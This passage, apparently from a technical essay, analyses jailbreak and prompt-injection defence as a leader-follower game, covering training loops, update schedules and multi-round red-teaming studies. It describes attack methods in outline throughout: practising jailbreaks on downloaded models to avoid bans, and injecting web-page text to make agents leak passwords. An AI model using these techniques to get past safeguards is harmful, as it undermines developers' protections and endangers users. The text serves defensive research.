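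Suppose the follower sees the commitment only 99% of the time. If the leader always used the first mixture, a follower who couldn't see it would guess it and play EL. The leader would then do better to switch to the second mixture, which earns the same when seen and about 9.89 when the follower plays EL without seeing it. In equilibrium, the leader tosses a coin to choose between the two mixtures. The follower cooperates after seeing which one was chosen, but can't guess it otherwise. For a developer, this would mean secretly drawing one of two filter settings and then running it long enough for observers to learn which it is. In the earlier two-by-two game, revealing the draw in this way would lose much of the value of commitment.

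Attackers may also see some parts of a defence and miss others. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) analyses this case in general terms. Anyone can count a chatbot's refusals, but few can tell how often its developer investigates suspicious sessions, because they may lose an account each time they try to find out. Refusals block even an attacker who hasn't studied them, but investigations that come too late to stop an attack are useful only if attackers expect them. The chance that attackers observe the defence therefore matters most for the part that is hardest to see. A developer may raise $p$ by publishing its rules on data retention and bans, provided that attackers believe it follows them.

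### Attackers who practise on another model

If a jailbreak found on one model also works on another, an attacker can search for it on a model whose weights he has downloaded, without risking an account, and send only the finished prompt to the target. This weakens bans, which deter attackers by putting their accounts at risk each time they probe the target. It also means that hiding the defender's policy doesn't make the game simultaneous if attackers can study a similar policy.

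Evidence on how well attacks carry over from one model to another is mixed. Jailbreaks collected from public use succeeded 36% and 49% of the time on the two original models that Paulus and colleagues tested in 2025, although nobody had adapted the prompts to either model. Anthropic reported in 2026 that when an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5, using single requests for help with cyberattacks, the model complied with none of the requests.

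Fable 5 has dedicated filters and the two smaller models had none, so the difference may reflect the filters more than the models. Developers can also prepare most easily for known techniques, and Nasr and colleagues showed that resistance to fixed attacks is a poor predictor of resistance to adapted ones. Anthropic says that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief initial test. The evidence suggests that attackers may need to observe a well-defended model before they can jailbreak it, which brings the game closer to the Stackelberg model.

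Fable and Mythos are an extreme case of similarity because they share weights. A prompt that gets past the refusals trained into one should usually get past those trained into the other, leaving only the filters to block the answer.

### Commitment until the next update

A hosted model's developer can change the defence after attackers have studied it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5, having suspended and then restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in between. It retrained or revised the model and adjusted the cybersecurity filters, but kept the same biological safeguards. The adjusted filters allow users to search source code for vulnerabilities and wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. In September, attackers could still use some of what they had learned about the biological safeguards in June, but their knowledge of the cybersecurity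 filters might be out of date.

These dates come from one developer, and they don't establish how often defences change, because a developer can revise a filter without releasing a model. But they show that a public defence can stay in place for weeks or months, which is plenty of time for an attack that takes days to develop.

A developer can also commit to a rule for making changes. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) models a defender that switches between configurations of a computer system. The defender commits to the probability of each switch and to how long each configuration lasts. The attacker knows these rules and the previous configuration, but not the current one. If a configuration lasts $\tau$ days and the attacker needs $\xi$ days to break it, he benefits only for the remaining $\tau - \xi$ days, or not at all if $\xi$ is larger than $\tau$.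 Each switch reduces the defender's payoff, so it shouldn't switch constantly.

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose each update costs the developer $m$, a working jailbreak costs it $L$ per day, and attackers need $x$ days to find a new one. If it updates every $T$ days, with $T$ at least $x$, its average daily loss is

$$\frac{m + L(T-x)}{T} = L + \frac{m - Lx}{T}$$

Let $m = 12$, $L = 3$ and $x = 10$. Never updating costs 3 per day, updating every 20 days costs 2.1, and updating every 10 days costs 1.2. Updating every 5 days also keeps attackers out but costs 2.4. The developer should therefore update just as attackers are about to break through.

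Updates are less useful when attackers can reuse what they learned from the old version. If this lets them break the new version in only 5 days, the best schedule is an update every 5 days, at 2.4 per day. If they need less than 4 days, updating is worse than not updating. A developer that wants to escape the first mover's position therefore has to update often enough and change the defence enough each time that old attacks stop working.

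## How the order of moves changes the training algorithm

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both update the attacker and the defender together, and each update treats the other side as fixed. A developer that expects attackers to study its model after release can instead train the attacker much faster than the defender, so that the defender always faces something close to a best response. Alternatively, it can compute how the attacker would respond to each change in the defender and include that response in the defender's update.

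### Three training loops

Write $\theta$ for the defender's weights, $\psi$ for the attacker's, and $u_D$ and $u_A$ for their average payoffs. Training moves each set of weights a small step, of size $\alpha$, in the direction that raises its owner's payoff. With simultaneous updates, the loop is:

```
repeat:
    g_D = ∂u_D/∂θ        (ψ held fixed)
    g_A = ∂u_A/∂ψ        (θ held fixed)
    θ = θ + α g_D
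    ψ = ψ + α g_A
```

With a fast attacker and a slow defender, it becomes:

```
repeat:
    repeat K times:
        ψ = ψ + α ∂u_A/∂ψ
    θ = θ + α ∂u_D/∂θ    (ψ held fixed)
```

Training can give the attacker $K$ updates for each defender update. If all the steps are small, updating both sides once per round with the attacker's steps $K$ times larger than the defender's has nearly the same effect. Researchers call both methods two-timescale training.

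Leader-aware training changes the last line:

```
repeat:
    repeat K times:
        ψ = ψ + α ∂u_A/∂ψ
    J = estimate of how the attacker's best response shifts with θ
    θ = θ + α (∂u_D/∂θ + Jᵀ ∂u_D/∂ψ)
```

### The leader's gradient

Let $\psi^*(\theta)$ be the attacker's best response to the defender $\theta$. A defender that commits first wants to maximise $u_D(\theta, \psi^*(\theta))$, which depends on $\theta$ directly and also through the attacker's response. By the chain rule, its slope is

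$$\frac{d u_D}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial u_D}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial u_D}{\partial \psi}$$

The first term is the direct one, which all three loops use. The second term is the defender's sensitivity to the attacker's weights multiplied by the rate at which the attacker's best response shifts as the defender changes.

The attacker's own optimum determines that rate. At a best response, no small change in $\psi$ helps the attacker, so

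$$\frac{\partial u_A}{\partial \psi}\big(\theta, \psi^*(\theta)\big) = 0$$

This holds for every $\theta$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\theta$ is also zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2 u_A}{\partial\psi\,\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial^2 u_A}{\partial\psi^2}\,\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 u_A}{\partial\psi^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 u_A}{\partial\psi\,\partial\theta}$$

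The implicit-function formula requires the Hessian $\partial^2 u_A/\partial\psi^2$, the matrix of second derivatives, to be invertible. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) base their learning rule for the leader on this formula in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*.

A program can instead *unroll* the attacker's training by running $K$ attacker updates, recording them, and differentiating through the whole sequence. This needs no matrix inverse, but it predicts only what the attacker would do in $K$ steps.

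### When the second term vanishes

In a zero-sum game $u_D = -u_A$, so $\partial u_D/\partial\psi = -\partial u_A/\partial\psi$. If the attacker has fully converged, the right side is zero, so the second term is also zero, however strongly the attacker would respond to a change in the defender. Economists call this the envelope theorem. A developer in a smooth zero-sum game therefore doesn't need a new gradient as long as the attacker is good enough.

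An example from Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, shows what happens when the attacker is not good enough. Each side has a single weight, $x$ for the defender and $y$ for the attacker, and the attacker gains what the defender loses:

$$f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$$

The attacker's best response is $y = 2.5x$, which makes the defender's worst-case loss $5.25x^2$, with slope $10.5x$. The defender should therefore choose $x = 0$.

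At $x = 1$ against a fully trained attacker, $y = 2.5$ and the direct term is $-2x + 5y = 10.5$, which equals the correct total. Against an untrained attacker at $y = 0$, the direct term is $-2$, so it moves the defender away from 0, towards settings that a trained attacker would exploit. The second term is then $12.5$, which brings the total back to $10.5$. More attacker training would also have fixed the problem. At $x = 1$ the direct term has the right sign once $y$ exceeds 0.4, only 16% of the way from 0 to the best response.

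The two sides' step sizes also determine whether training converges in this game. If both sides update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, the weights circle the solution and their distance from it grows by about 10% per step. If the defender's step size is a fifth as large, the distance shrinks by about 6% per step.

Few training schemes are exactly zero-sum, even if one side's score is the other's score negated. Most also penalise the attacker for drifting from its starting version. If the penalty is $\beta K(\psi)$ and only the attacker pays it, then $u_A = -u_D - \beta K(\psi)$, and at the attacker's optimum

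$$\frac{\partial u_D}{\partial\psi} = -\beta\,\frac{\partial K}{\partial\psi}$$

The penalty keeps the attacker from doing all the damage it could, so part of the second term remains, and a larger $\beta$ usually leaves more of it.

### When a stronger attacker does not help

In a general-sum game the second term usually survives even if the attacker has converged. The lethal-dose game can show this after a small change. In its original form all attackers have the same costs and switch together when the refusal rate passes 75%, so their response has no useful slope anywhere. Let each attacker instead gain 1 from an answer, and let the cost of a try vary evenly across attackers from 0 to 1. If the model answers a share $a$ of the requests, an attacker tries when the cost is below $a$, so the share $e$ who try is also $a$. Helping all the harmless users is worth 1, and answering all the attackers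 would do 2 of harm:

$$u_D = a - 2ae, \qquad u_A = ae - \tfrac12 e^2$$

The direct term, $1 - 2e$, is zero when half the attackers try, so training with that term alone settles at $a = e = \tfrac12$, a Nash equilibrium where the defender earns 0. Running the attacker for more steps changes nothing, because the attackers are already playing a best response there.

The second term is $-2a$, since $\partial u_D/\partial e = -2a$ and $de^*/da = 1$. Including it makes the slope $1 - 4a$ once the attackers have responded, so training converges to $a = \tfrac14$. The defender answers half as many requests and gets a payoff of 0.125, because fewer attackers think it is worth trying.

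Unrolling gives results in between. The table assumes that each update moves the attacker half the remaining distance to its best response, and that the attacker keeps its weights from one round to the next.

| Attacker updates the gradient passes through | Requests answered | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.111 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.122 |
| All, to convergence | 25% | 0.125 |

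A single step gives most of the gain here, but the resulting defender is neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg solution. Fiez and colleagues observe the same of LOLA, a method by Foerster and colleagues in which a player accounts for its opponent's next learning step.

The two examples separate the remedies:

| | Attacker fully trained | Attacker undertrained |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | The direct term is enough | Train the attacker further, or add the second term |
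| General-sum | Add the second term | Add the second term and train the attacker further |

### What the theory guarantees

Most theory covers zero-sum games. Jin and colleagues define a *local minimax point*, a local version of the defender's best commitment. At such a point, the attacker can't gain from a small change, and the defender can't gain from a small change once the attacker has made a small adjustment in response. At a local Nash equilibrium, the defender can't gain from a small change while the attacker stays put. The point $x = y = 0$ in the example above is local minimax but not local Nash.

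As the attacker's speed advantage in two-timescale training grows without limit, the stable resting points become exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate points where the attacker's Hessian has no inverse. No fixed ratio of the two players' speeds guarantees this, because for any ratio there is a game in which a local minimax point is unstable, and another in which training can settle at a point that is optimal under neither order of moves.

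A second result covers an attacker that is retrained to near-optimality before each defender step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between its payoff and that of the best possible attack, and let $\ell$ bound how quickly the payoff's gradient can change. After $T$ steps, the expected squared gradient norm of a slightly smoothed version of the defender's worst-case loss is at most $4\ell\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Longer training shrinks only the $1/\sqrt{T}$ term, so reducing the rest of the bound requires a better attacker. A training run can show that the attacker has stopped improving, but not how close it is to the best possible attack, which is what $\varepsilon$ measures.

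The smoothing is needed because the worst-case loss can have kinks where two attacks tie. Jin and colleagues give a game in which the defender's best setting is at one of these kinks, and a gradient computed against either attack pushes the defender away from that setting. Similarly, a defender trained against one disguise at a time would keep switching which disguise it defends against.

Fiez and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, the only stable resting points of the leader-aware rule are local Stackelberg equilibria. In general-sum games, the rule can also settle at points that are not Stackelberg equilibria, even though it uses the correct gradient. They also tried random matrices to see whether simultaneous updates in a zero-sum game could settle at a point where the attacker was locally optimal but the defender's commitment wasn't, and found it quite difficult to produce one.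 This suggests that the main problem with simultaneous updates in zero-sum games is that they can fail to settle.

In experiments with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it, the leader-aware rule removed the cycling that simultaneous updates can cause. When simultaneous updates converged, they sometimes reached Stackelberg equilibria that were not Nash equilibria, and the networks performed well at those equilibria.

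Degenerate points may matter for language models, because many changes to a large network's weights hardly alter what it writes, so the attacker's Hessian is nearly singular. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) shows that ordinary two-timescale training may avoid desirable degenerate points. Its remedy is extragradient, which takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them for the real step.

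### Unrolled training for language tasks

*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied unrolling to language models several years before the current work on jailbreaks. The follower is a small disturbance $\delta$, added to the numerical vectors that represent the input words and chosen to change the model's output as much as possible. The model learns to do its task while keeping its output steady. The method, SALT, differentiates through the follower's $K$ steps.

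They compared it with SMART, a similar method without the second term. The first four rows use BLEU, a score for translation quality.

| Test | No adversary | SMART | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 30.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| German to English | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French to English | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English to German | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| GLUE, language understanding | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

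One or two unrolled steps were enough. But SMART also uses a different optimisation procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the second term.

Zuo and colleagues wanted better performance on ordinary text rather than resistance to attack, and they kept $K$ small so that the adversary would not become too strong. Their game is also effectively zero-sum, because the disturbance doesn't affect the model's loss on the undisturbed text. If the follower fully converged, the second term would vanish, so the method depends on the follower being undertrained.

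A jailbreak defender trained this way could learn merely to misdirect the simulated attacker's search, because the unrolled gradient rewards any change that makes that attacker do worse after $K$ steps. An attacker with a different search method wouldn't be misled. Zuo and colleagues tested SALT on difficult questions that people had written to fool models, and its accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 47.8% for SMART, but none of those people had adapted their questions to SALT.

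### Stackelberg methods for preference training

Since at least 2024, researchers have applied leader-follower training to large language models, mostly to teach them which answers people prefer. None of the preference-training work described here studies jailbreaks.

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) train a leader to answer a prompt and a follower to improve on that answer. A preference model compares the two answers. The follower sees the leader's answer rather than its whole policy, so the leader gains nothing from randomising, unlike in a standard Stackelberg game. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss apart from the penalties for drifting, and both penalties enter a single shared objective with opposite signs. The leader can therefore use the direct term alone while the follower learns faster.

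The experiments compared the method with RLOO, which trains a model on a numerical reward, and Nash-MD-PG, which looks for a Nash equilibrium. All three started from Qwen2.5 0.5B. The preference model favoured the leader's answers over RLOO's 61.3% of the time, but over Nash-MD-PG's only 50.3% of the time. It favoured the follower's revisions over Nash-MD-PG's answers 59.4% of the time. Compared with Nash-MD-PG, the order of moves made almost no difference to the quality of the first answer, and the gain came from the revisions. In a jailbreak game, the follower would be the attacker.

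Even the difference in speed is less clear in practice than in theory. According to the preprint *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training two models with billions of parameters at once takes too much memory, so one model plays both roles. The program gives the follower's part of the loss more weight, five times as much in the best run, but every update changes both players.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, come closest to an attack. They look for pairs of answers that a preference model ranks wrongly. The leader writes an answer, and the follower writes an alternative on which a group of preference models will disagree as much as possible. The leader tries to write answers that leave little room for disagreement. Both pay a penalty for drifting, with strengths $\tau^L$ and $\tau^F$, and again the penalties keep the game zero-sum.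 For prompt $x$, the leader's equilibrium policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{V(x,y)}{\tau^L}\right)$$

where $V(x,y)$ is the most disagreement the follower can cause after answer $y$, less its penalty. Their algorithm pairs a slow leader with a fast follower, and they prove that it converges to this equilibrium when each player can set the probability of every answer separately. The proof doesn't cover the version for neural networks. In small experiments, the trained models produced more pairs that the preference models both disagreed about and, on average, ranked wrongly.

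The follower can be something other than a language model. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the follower choose the worst distribution of preferences within a set distance of the data, which protects the leader against mislabelled examples. Their method needed 2,000 human-labelled preferences, about a thirtieth of the usual number. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes two methods, STA-RLHF and SPAC, in which the language model leads and the reward model follows. Unlike STA-RLHF, SPAC updates both sides at the same speed.

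### Obstacles with language models

Zuo and colleagues could differentiate through their adversary because it changes continuous numbers. A jailbreak consists of words, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. An adversary that edits word vectors avoids this problem, but the vectors it finds may not correspond to any text that a user could type.

Reinforcement learning gets round the difficulty by sampling. If the attacker $\rho_\psi$ writes prompt $q$, the defender $\pi_\theta$ writes reply $r$, and $R_A$ is the attacker's reward, then

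$$\frac{\partial^2 u_A}{\partial\psi\,\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[R_A(q,r)\;\nabla_\psi \log\rho_\psi(q)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r\mid q)^{\top}\right]$$

A program can estimate this average from finished conversations, but the formula multiplies two gradients, each of which is already a noisy sum over every word in a prompt or reply. The program must then combine the result with the inverse of the attacker's Hessian, which has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with 8 billion weights. It can avoid writing out the matrix by computing its product with one vector at a time. Zuo and colleagues needed two backward passes through the network for each such product.

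They also explain why unrolling worked for them when it had often worked poorly in generative adversarial networks. There the follower was a whole network, and differentiating through its many weights gave very noisy gradients, whereas their follower had only as many numbers as a word vector. An attacker that is itself a language model is much more like the follower in a generative adversarial network.

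Two recent papers on reinforcement learning try to estimate the leader's gradient, called the hypergradient, from samples. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method on small problems, including a three-state game, against baselines that use only the direct term. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) covers the case where the leader can't inspect how the follower works. In one continuous game, training became unstable near the best policy. The second term had almost vanished there, but the other terms kept changing the leader's policy, so the learned value estimates became inaccurate.

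Retraining the attacker also takes a lot of compute. A run of 200 rounds that updates each model once per round makes 400 updates. With ten attacker updates per round, the same compute covers 36 rounds. It covers 13 if each round also includes ten Hessian products, assuming each product takes two backward passes and each pass takes about as much compute as an update. Training the attacker beforehand makes it stronger with less compute. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) does this to keep the defender from dominating when the two models later train together.

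No published jailbreak study appears to have compared leader-aware training with simultaneous training at equal compute. Han and Zhu's defender leads in that it replies before the attacker's next prompt, which is separate from differentiating through the attacker's learning. A fair comparison would give all three loops the same GPU-hours, then test each finished defender against new attackers trained to break it. It would also use two sets of payoffs, one zero-sum and one in which each attempt lowers the attacker's payoff and the attacker can choose not to attack. If leader-aware training did better only with the second set, the second term would be the likely reason. If it also did better with the first, the attacker in the other two loops was probably too weak.

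## Defenders trained last against outdated attackers

Many developers collect attacks against the current model, train it to resist them and repeat this a few times before release, but never train an attacker and a defender side by side. Training the defender is the last step, so nobody has yet attacked the version that users get.

### From follower to leader

The attackers may be people. Meta had more than 350 people attack Llama 2-Chat during its development, and they produced 14 batches of prompts over several months, as Ge, Zhou and colleagues recount in *MART* (2023). Whoever writes the attacks, the procedure has the same outline:

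```
for round t = 1 to T:
    a_t = the best attacks found against d_(t-1)
    d_t = d_(t-1), trained further on a_t
release d_T
```

If every step works perfectly, the attacks $a_T$ are a best response to the defender $d_{T-1}$, and the released defender $d_T$ is a best response to $a_T$. The defender is the follower during training, because it sees the attacks before it changes. On release it becomes the leader, but the attacks it learned from came from an attacker trained against an earlier version of the defender.

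In a zero-sum game with defender payoff $V$, this makes the developer's last measurement too optimistic:

$$\min_a V(d_T,a) \;\le\; \max_d \min_a V(d,a) \;\le\; \min_a \max_d V(d,a) \;\le\; V(d_T,a_T)$$

The right end is the score after the last defence round. It is at least as high as the best payoff any defender could guarantee. The left end is the released model's score after attackers have responded to it.

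The gap can be as large as the game allows. Suppose the defender from the earlier example, which can close only one of two loopholes, starts with the first one closed.

| Step | Open loophole | Attacker uses | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, attack | Second | Second | 100% |
| Round 1, defence | First | Second | 0% |
| Round 2, attack | First | First | 100% |
| Round 2, defence | Second | First | 0% |
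| Round 3, attack | Second | Second | 100% |
| Round 3, defence | First | Second | 0% |

After two rounds the defender is back where it started. A developer will report that no attacks succeed if it stops after a defence round, and that all of them succeed if it stops after an attack round, but it has made no progress in either case.

### Fixed tests and fresh attacks

MART, or Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming, replaces the human attackers with a language model. The attacker and the target both start from Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. In each round, the attacker writes prompts similar to those that worked before, the target answers them, and two reward models score the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that draw unsafe answers go into the attacker's training data, and answers that are both safe and helpful go into the target's. In most rounds the target writes only one answer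 per prompt, so it learns from attacks it has just withstood rather than from those that succeeded.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

| Prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, similar to the training seeds | 31.38 | 15.43 | 10.11 | 5.85 | 4.79 |
| Fixed set from Anthropic | 26.73 | 15.05 | 9.99 | 7.31 | 6.92 |
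| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.74 | 31.89 | 20.33 | 10.21 |

In the second round, failures on the two fixed prompt sets, which existed before training began, fell by about a third, while the attacker's new prompts worked slightly more often. By the fourth round, new prompts still succeeded about twice as often as those in the first fixed set. Ge and colleagues don't say whether they measured the last row before or after each round's update to the target. Even if they measured it afterwards, the attacker had learned from its successes against earlier targets, so 10.21% isn't the success rate of an attacker trained against the final model.

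They stopped after four rounds because only about 10% of new prompts were succeeding, which made it hard to collect enough training data. Training therefore ended when one particular attacker ran short of successes. They suggest that further progress would take human attackers or other attack methods. The reward model that scored these tests had also guided the training. It flagged 4.8% of the final model's answers on the first set, while human raters flagged 8.0%.

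*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar procedure to DuoGuard, a filter that labels text as harmful or harmless. A generator rewrites each labelled example in eight ways, in English, French, German or Spanish. Every rewrite that the filter gets wrong is added to its training data, and the generator learns to prefer these rewrites to ones the filter gets right. In the last round, both updates use labels from the previous filter, so the generator never trains against the finished one.

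DuoGuard's final test used six existing benchmarks. With 0.5 billion parameters, it had an average F-measure of 74.9 in English, compared with 63.4 for a version of LlamaGuard 3 sixteen times its size. The filter also improved from round to round, most in Spanish and German. But much of that improvement may come from having more text in languages other than English, which would help even if none of it were adversarial. English made up 81% of the original data but only 13% of the first round's synthetic data.

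### Keeping old attackers in the mix

DuoGuard keeps the mistakes from every earlier round and retrains the filter from scratch on all of them, which should stop it from forgetting old attacks. A developer can also keep the earlier attackers, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*. Their method, ARLAS, trains web-browsing agents to resist prompt injection. The agent carries out tasks while holding a user's private details, such as a password, and the attacker inserts text into the web pages to make the agent leak them. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the game as zero-sum, although both sides lose a point if the agent fails its task without a leak.

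In each training episode, ARLAS draws the agent's opponent at random from all earlier versions of the attacker. The attacker always trains against the newest agent, so it is not rewarded for tricks that work only on older agents. Wang and colleagues want to prevent the cycle in the two-loophole table, where an agent learns to resist one pattern of attack and forgets how to resist another.

Mixing old and new attacks in training helps only if the model's weights allow a compromise that partly blocks both kinds. If the defender can close only one loophole, an even mix of attacks succeeds half the time, and a fresh attacker still succeeds every time. The earlier example included a compromise setting that lets through 30% of attacks of either kind. A defender that trains only on the latest attacks never chooses this setting, because closing the loophole those attacks use cuts their success to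 zero. For a defender that trains on a mix, the compromise is the best choice as long as each loophole accounts for between 30% and 70% of the attacks.

The ARLAS tests paired attackers and agents from different stages of training, using Google's Gemma 3 12B and web tasks that were new to the agents. The table shows how often the attacker obtained private data, in percent.

| Attacker from | Original agent | Agent, iteration 5 | Agent, iteration 10 | Agent, iteration 15 |
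|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 5 | 29 | 24 | 19 | 19 |
| Iteration 10 | 44 | 41 | 31 | 25 |
| Iteration 15 | 55 | 45 | 42 | 37 |

Testing the last agent with the attacker from iteration 10 would give 25% rather than 37%. The later agents did at least as well as the earlier ones against every attacker, so there is no sign of the two-loophole cycle, in which each defender resists one attacker and loses to the next. With no attack, the share of tasks the agents completed rose from 38% to 56%, so they did not become safer by doing less.

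The strongest attacker succeeded 41% of the time against a version of the agent trained only against the newest attacker, compared with 34% against the ARLAS agent, which trained against the whole population. That comparison favours ARLAS because its agent had practised against earlier versions of the same attacker. The results for the attacker trained without a population are more telling, because it succeeded 10% of the time against the agent it had trained with and 6% against the ARLAS agent. However, the attackers and agents updated together, and no test used an attacker trained against the finished agent.

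### Smaller steps and joint training

In the two-loophole table, the defender alternates between fully protecting one loophole and fully protecting the other because each defence round trains it completely. It could instead protect each loophole partially, with each round making the loophole in use 20 points safer and the other 20 points weaker. Fresh attacks would then succeed 100%, 80% and 60% of the time, and stay at 60%. The success rate after each defence round would settle at 40%. The two measurements would end up 20 points apart instead of 100, but the developer would have to retrain the attacker for every small step.

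A penalty for drifting from the starting model also shortens the steps. Deng and colleagues prove that their alternating procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium if they choose the penalty's strength $\beta$ appropriately, and if generator and filter can set their output probabilities freely within certain limits. The two-loophole game shows why $\beta$ matters. Let both sides start from an even mixture and pay the same penalty. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the defender's distance from an even mixture by about

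$$\frac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

so the procedure converges if $\beta$ is above 0.5. At $\beta = 1$, a defender that starts with one loophole closed lets through 61% of the best fresh attacks after one round and 53% after two. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for AdvGame, it keeps swinging almost all the way. But a strong penalty also holds back useful learning, because it keeps the defender close to a starting model that may answer harmful prompts.

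AdvGame instead updates the attacker and defender jointly. Paulus and colleagues consider alternating rounds inefficient and potentially unstable, and Liu and colleagues argue that alternating makes attackers overfit to obsolete weaknesses while defenders lag behind new ones. With joint updates, each side trains against an opponent that is one small step out of date rather than a whole round. Small steps still seem to matter, since AdvGame did much worse without its slow-moving average of the weights.

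*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the attacker should keep learning. Its attacker writes whole tasks for an agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs. The defender earns rewards for staying safe and for completing the legitimate part of the task, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward. In a control experiment, the attacker kept writing new tasks but never learned from the outcomes. This is a better control than Self-RedTeam's defender-only runs, which contained no disguised requests.

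| Test | Original model | Attacker fixed | Attacker keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.11% | 31.01% | 22.91% |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.43% | 38.64% | 32.89% |

The experiment doesn't show that joint training is better than alternating rounds, because an attacker in alternating rounds also learns, only less often.

AgentSafeEvo also doesn't always train the defender against the strongest attack. Its learning algorithm compares several attempts by the defender at the same task. If an attack succeeds on every attempt, all the attempts may get the same low reward, and the defender learns nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore gave more weight to tasks on which the attempts differed, and attack success on Agent-SafetyBench fell from 22.91% to 17.84%.

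The 17.84% figure comes from a fixed benchmark. The final attacker succeeded against the same defender 49.82% of the time on tasks it wrote itself, and against the original model 92.59% of the time. The tasks differ, so the gap between 17.84% and 49.82% isn't all due to adaptation. The final attacker also stopped training when the defender did, so an attacker trained against the finished defender might do better still.

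Training can stabilise without being near an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues report that MAGIC's attacker improved early in training and that the game then stabilised, which they interpret as reaching an equilibrium. The game would also stabilise if the attacker had stopped finding new kinds of attack. Training a new attacker against the finished defender would help distinguish these explanations.

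### Ending with an attack round

A developer can freeze the defender, train new attackers against it and report their success rate. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes such a test for prompt injection, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended or undefended version of each model.

Developers may use stale attacks in training but fresh ones in tests, and one reason is the computation required. *PIPETTE* (2026), another defence against prompt injection, gathers its training attacks from the model as it was before any defensive training, then tests the trained model with attackers that know the defence and adapt to it. Attacks that search for a new prompt in each case are practical in a test, but take too much computation to produce the thousands of examples that training needs.

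Developers can also use an extra attack round to choose which version to release. MART, DuoGuard and ARLAS all return the last defender. A developer could instead save the defender from every round, train new attackers against each one and release the one that resists them best. This helps if one round produced a good compromise that a later round trained away, but not if the defender can only ever close one loophole, because then new attacks always succeed against every saved version. In the ARLAS table, the agent with the lowest worst-case rate is also the last one, from iteration 15.

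Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes the chosen model look better than it is, so the published figure should come from another set of attackers. The developer must also not train the chosen model on the successful attacks before release, because that would add another defence round and make the measurement out of date again.

### If patches generalise

Outdated attackers matter much less if training against one attack also protects the model against others. Suppose each defence round blocks the attacks it trains on and halves the success rate of all others. If fresh attacks succeed 80% of the time before training, they succeed 40%, 20% and 10% of the time after the first, second and third rounds. A developer that tested only with old attacks would still wrongly report a 0% success rate, but the error would shrink with each round.

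The ARLAS results offer some support for this view. The attacker from iteration 10 succeeded 31% of the time against the agent from the same iteration, compared with 44% against the original agent. Against the attacker from iteration 15, the iteration-10 agent had the same 13-point advantage over the original (42% compared with 55%). However, that later attacker had trained against later agents and had not been trained to exploit this one's weaknesses.

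*SecPO* (2026) tests a finished defender more directly. It combines adversarial training with a new objective for resisting prompt injection. The most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time against the resulting defender, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier trained defence. If further attacks do no better, the defender has generalised well beyond its training examples.

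Other evidence suggests the opposite. Ge and colleagues also trained their target on the unreadable suffixes that GCG produces. These drew more harmful answers than any other attack in the first round and became less effective once the target had trained on them, perhaps because their odd form made them easy to recognise. But this training brought only mediocre gains on ordinary harmful prompts. Using adapted attacks, Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tried, including several trained on examples of attacks.

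To settle the question for a particular method, a developer would need to save the defender after every round and train new attackers against each version, all from the same starting point and with the same budget. If patches generalise, the new attacks would become less successful with every round. If the defender only moves its weak spot, they would recover fully each time. At least one attacker should use a method not used in training, since a defender may learn to resist one style of attack without becoming safer in general. The developer would also need to count how many harmless requests each version answers, because a model that refuses more of everything would look as if its patches generalise. ARLAS and AgentSafeEvo have already produced most of what this test needs: a series of defenders and a set of tasks held out from training. A developer would still have to train an attacker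 against each defender once it is frozen.

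## Open-weight models trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks

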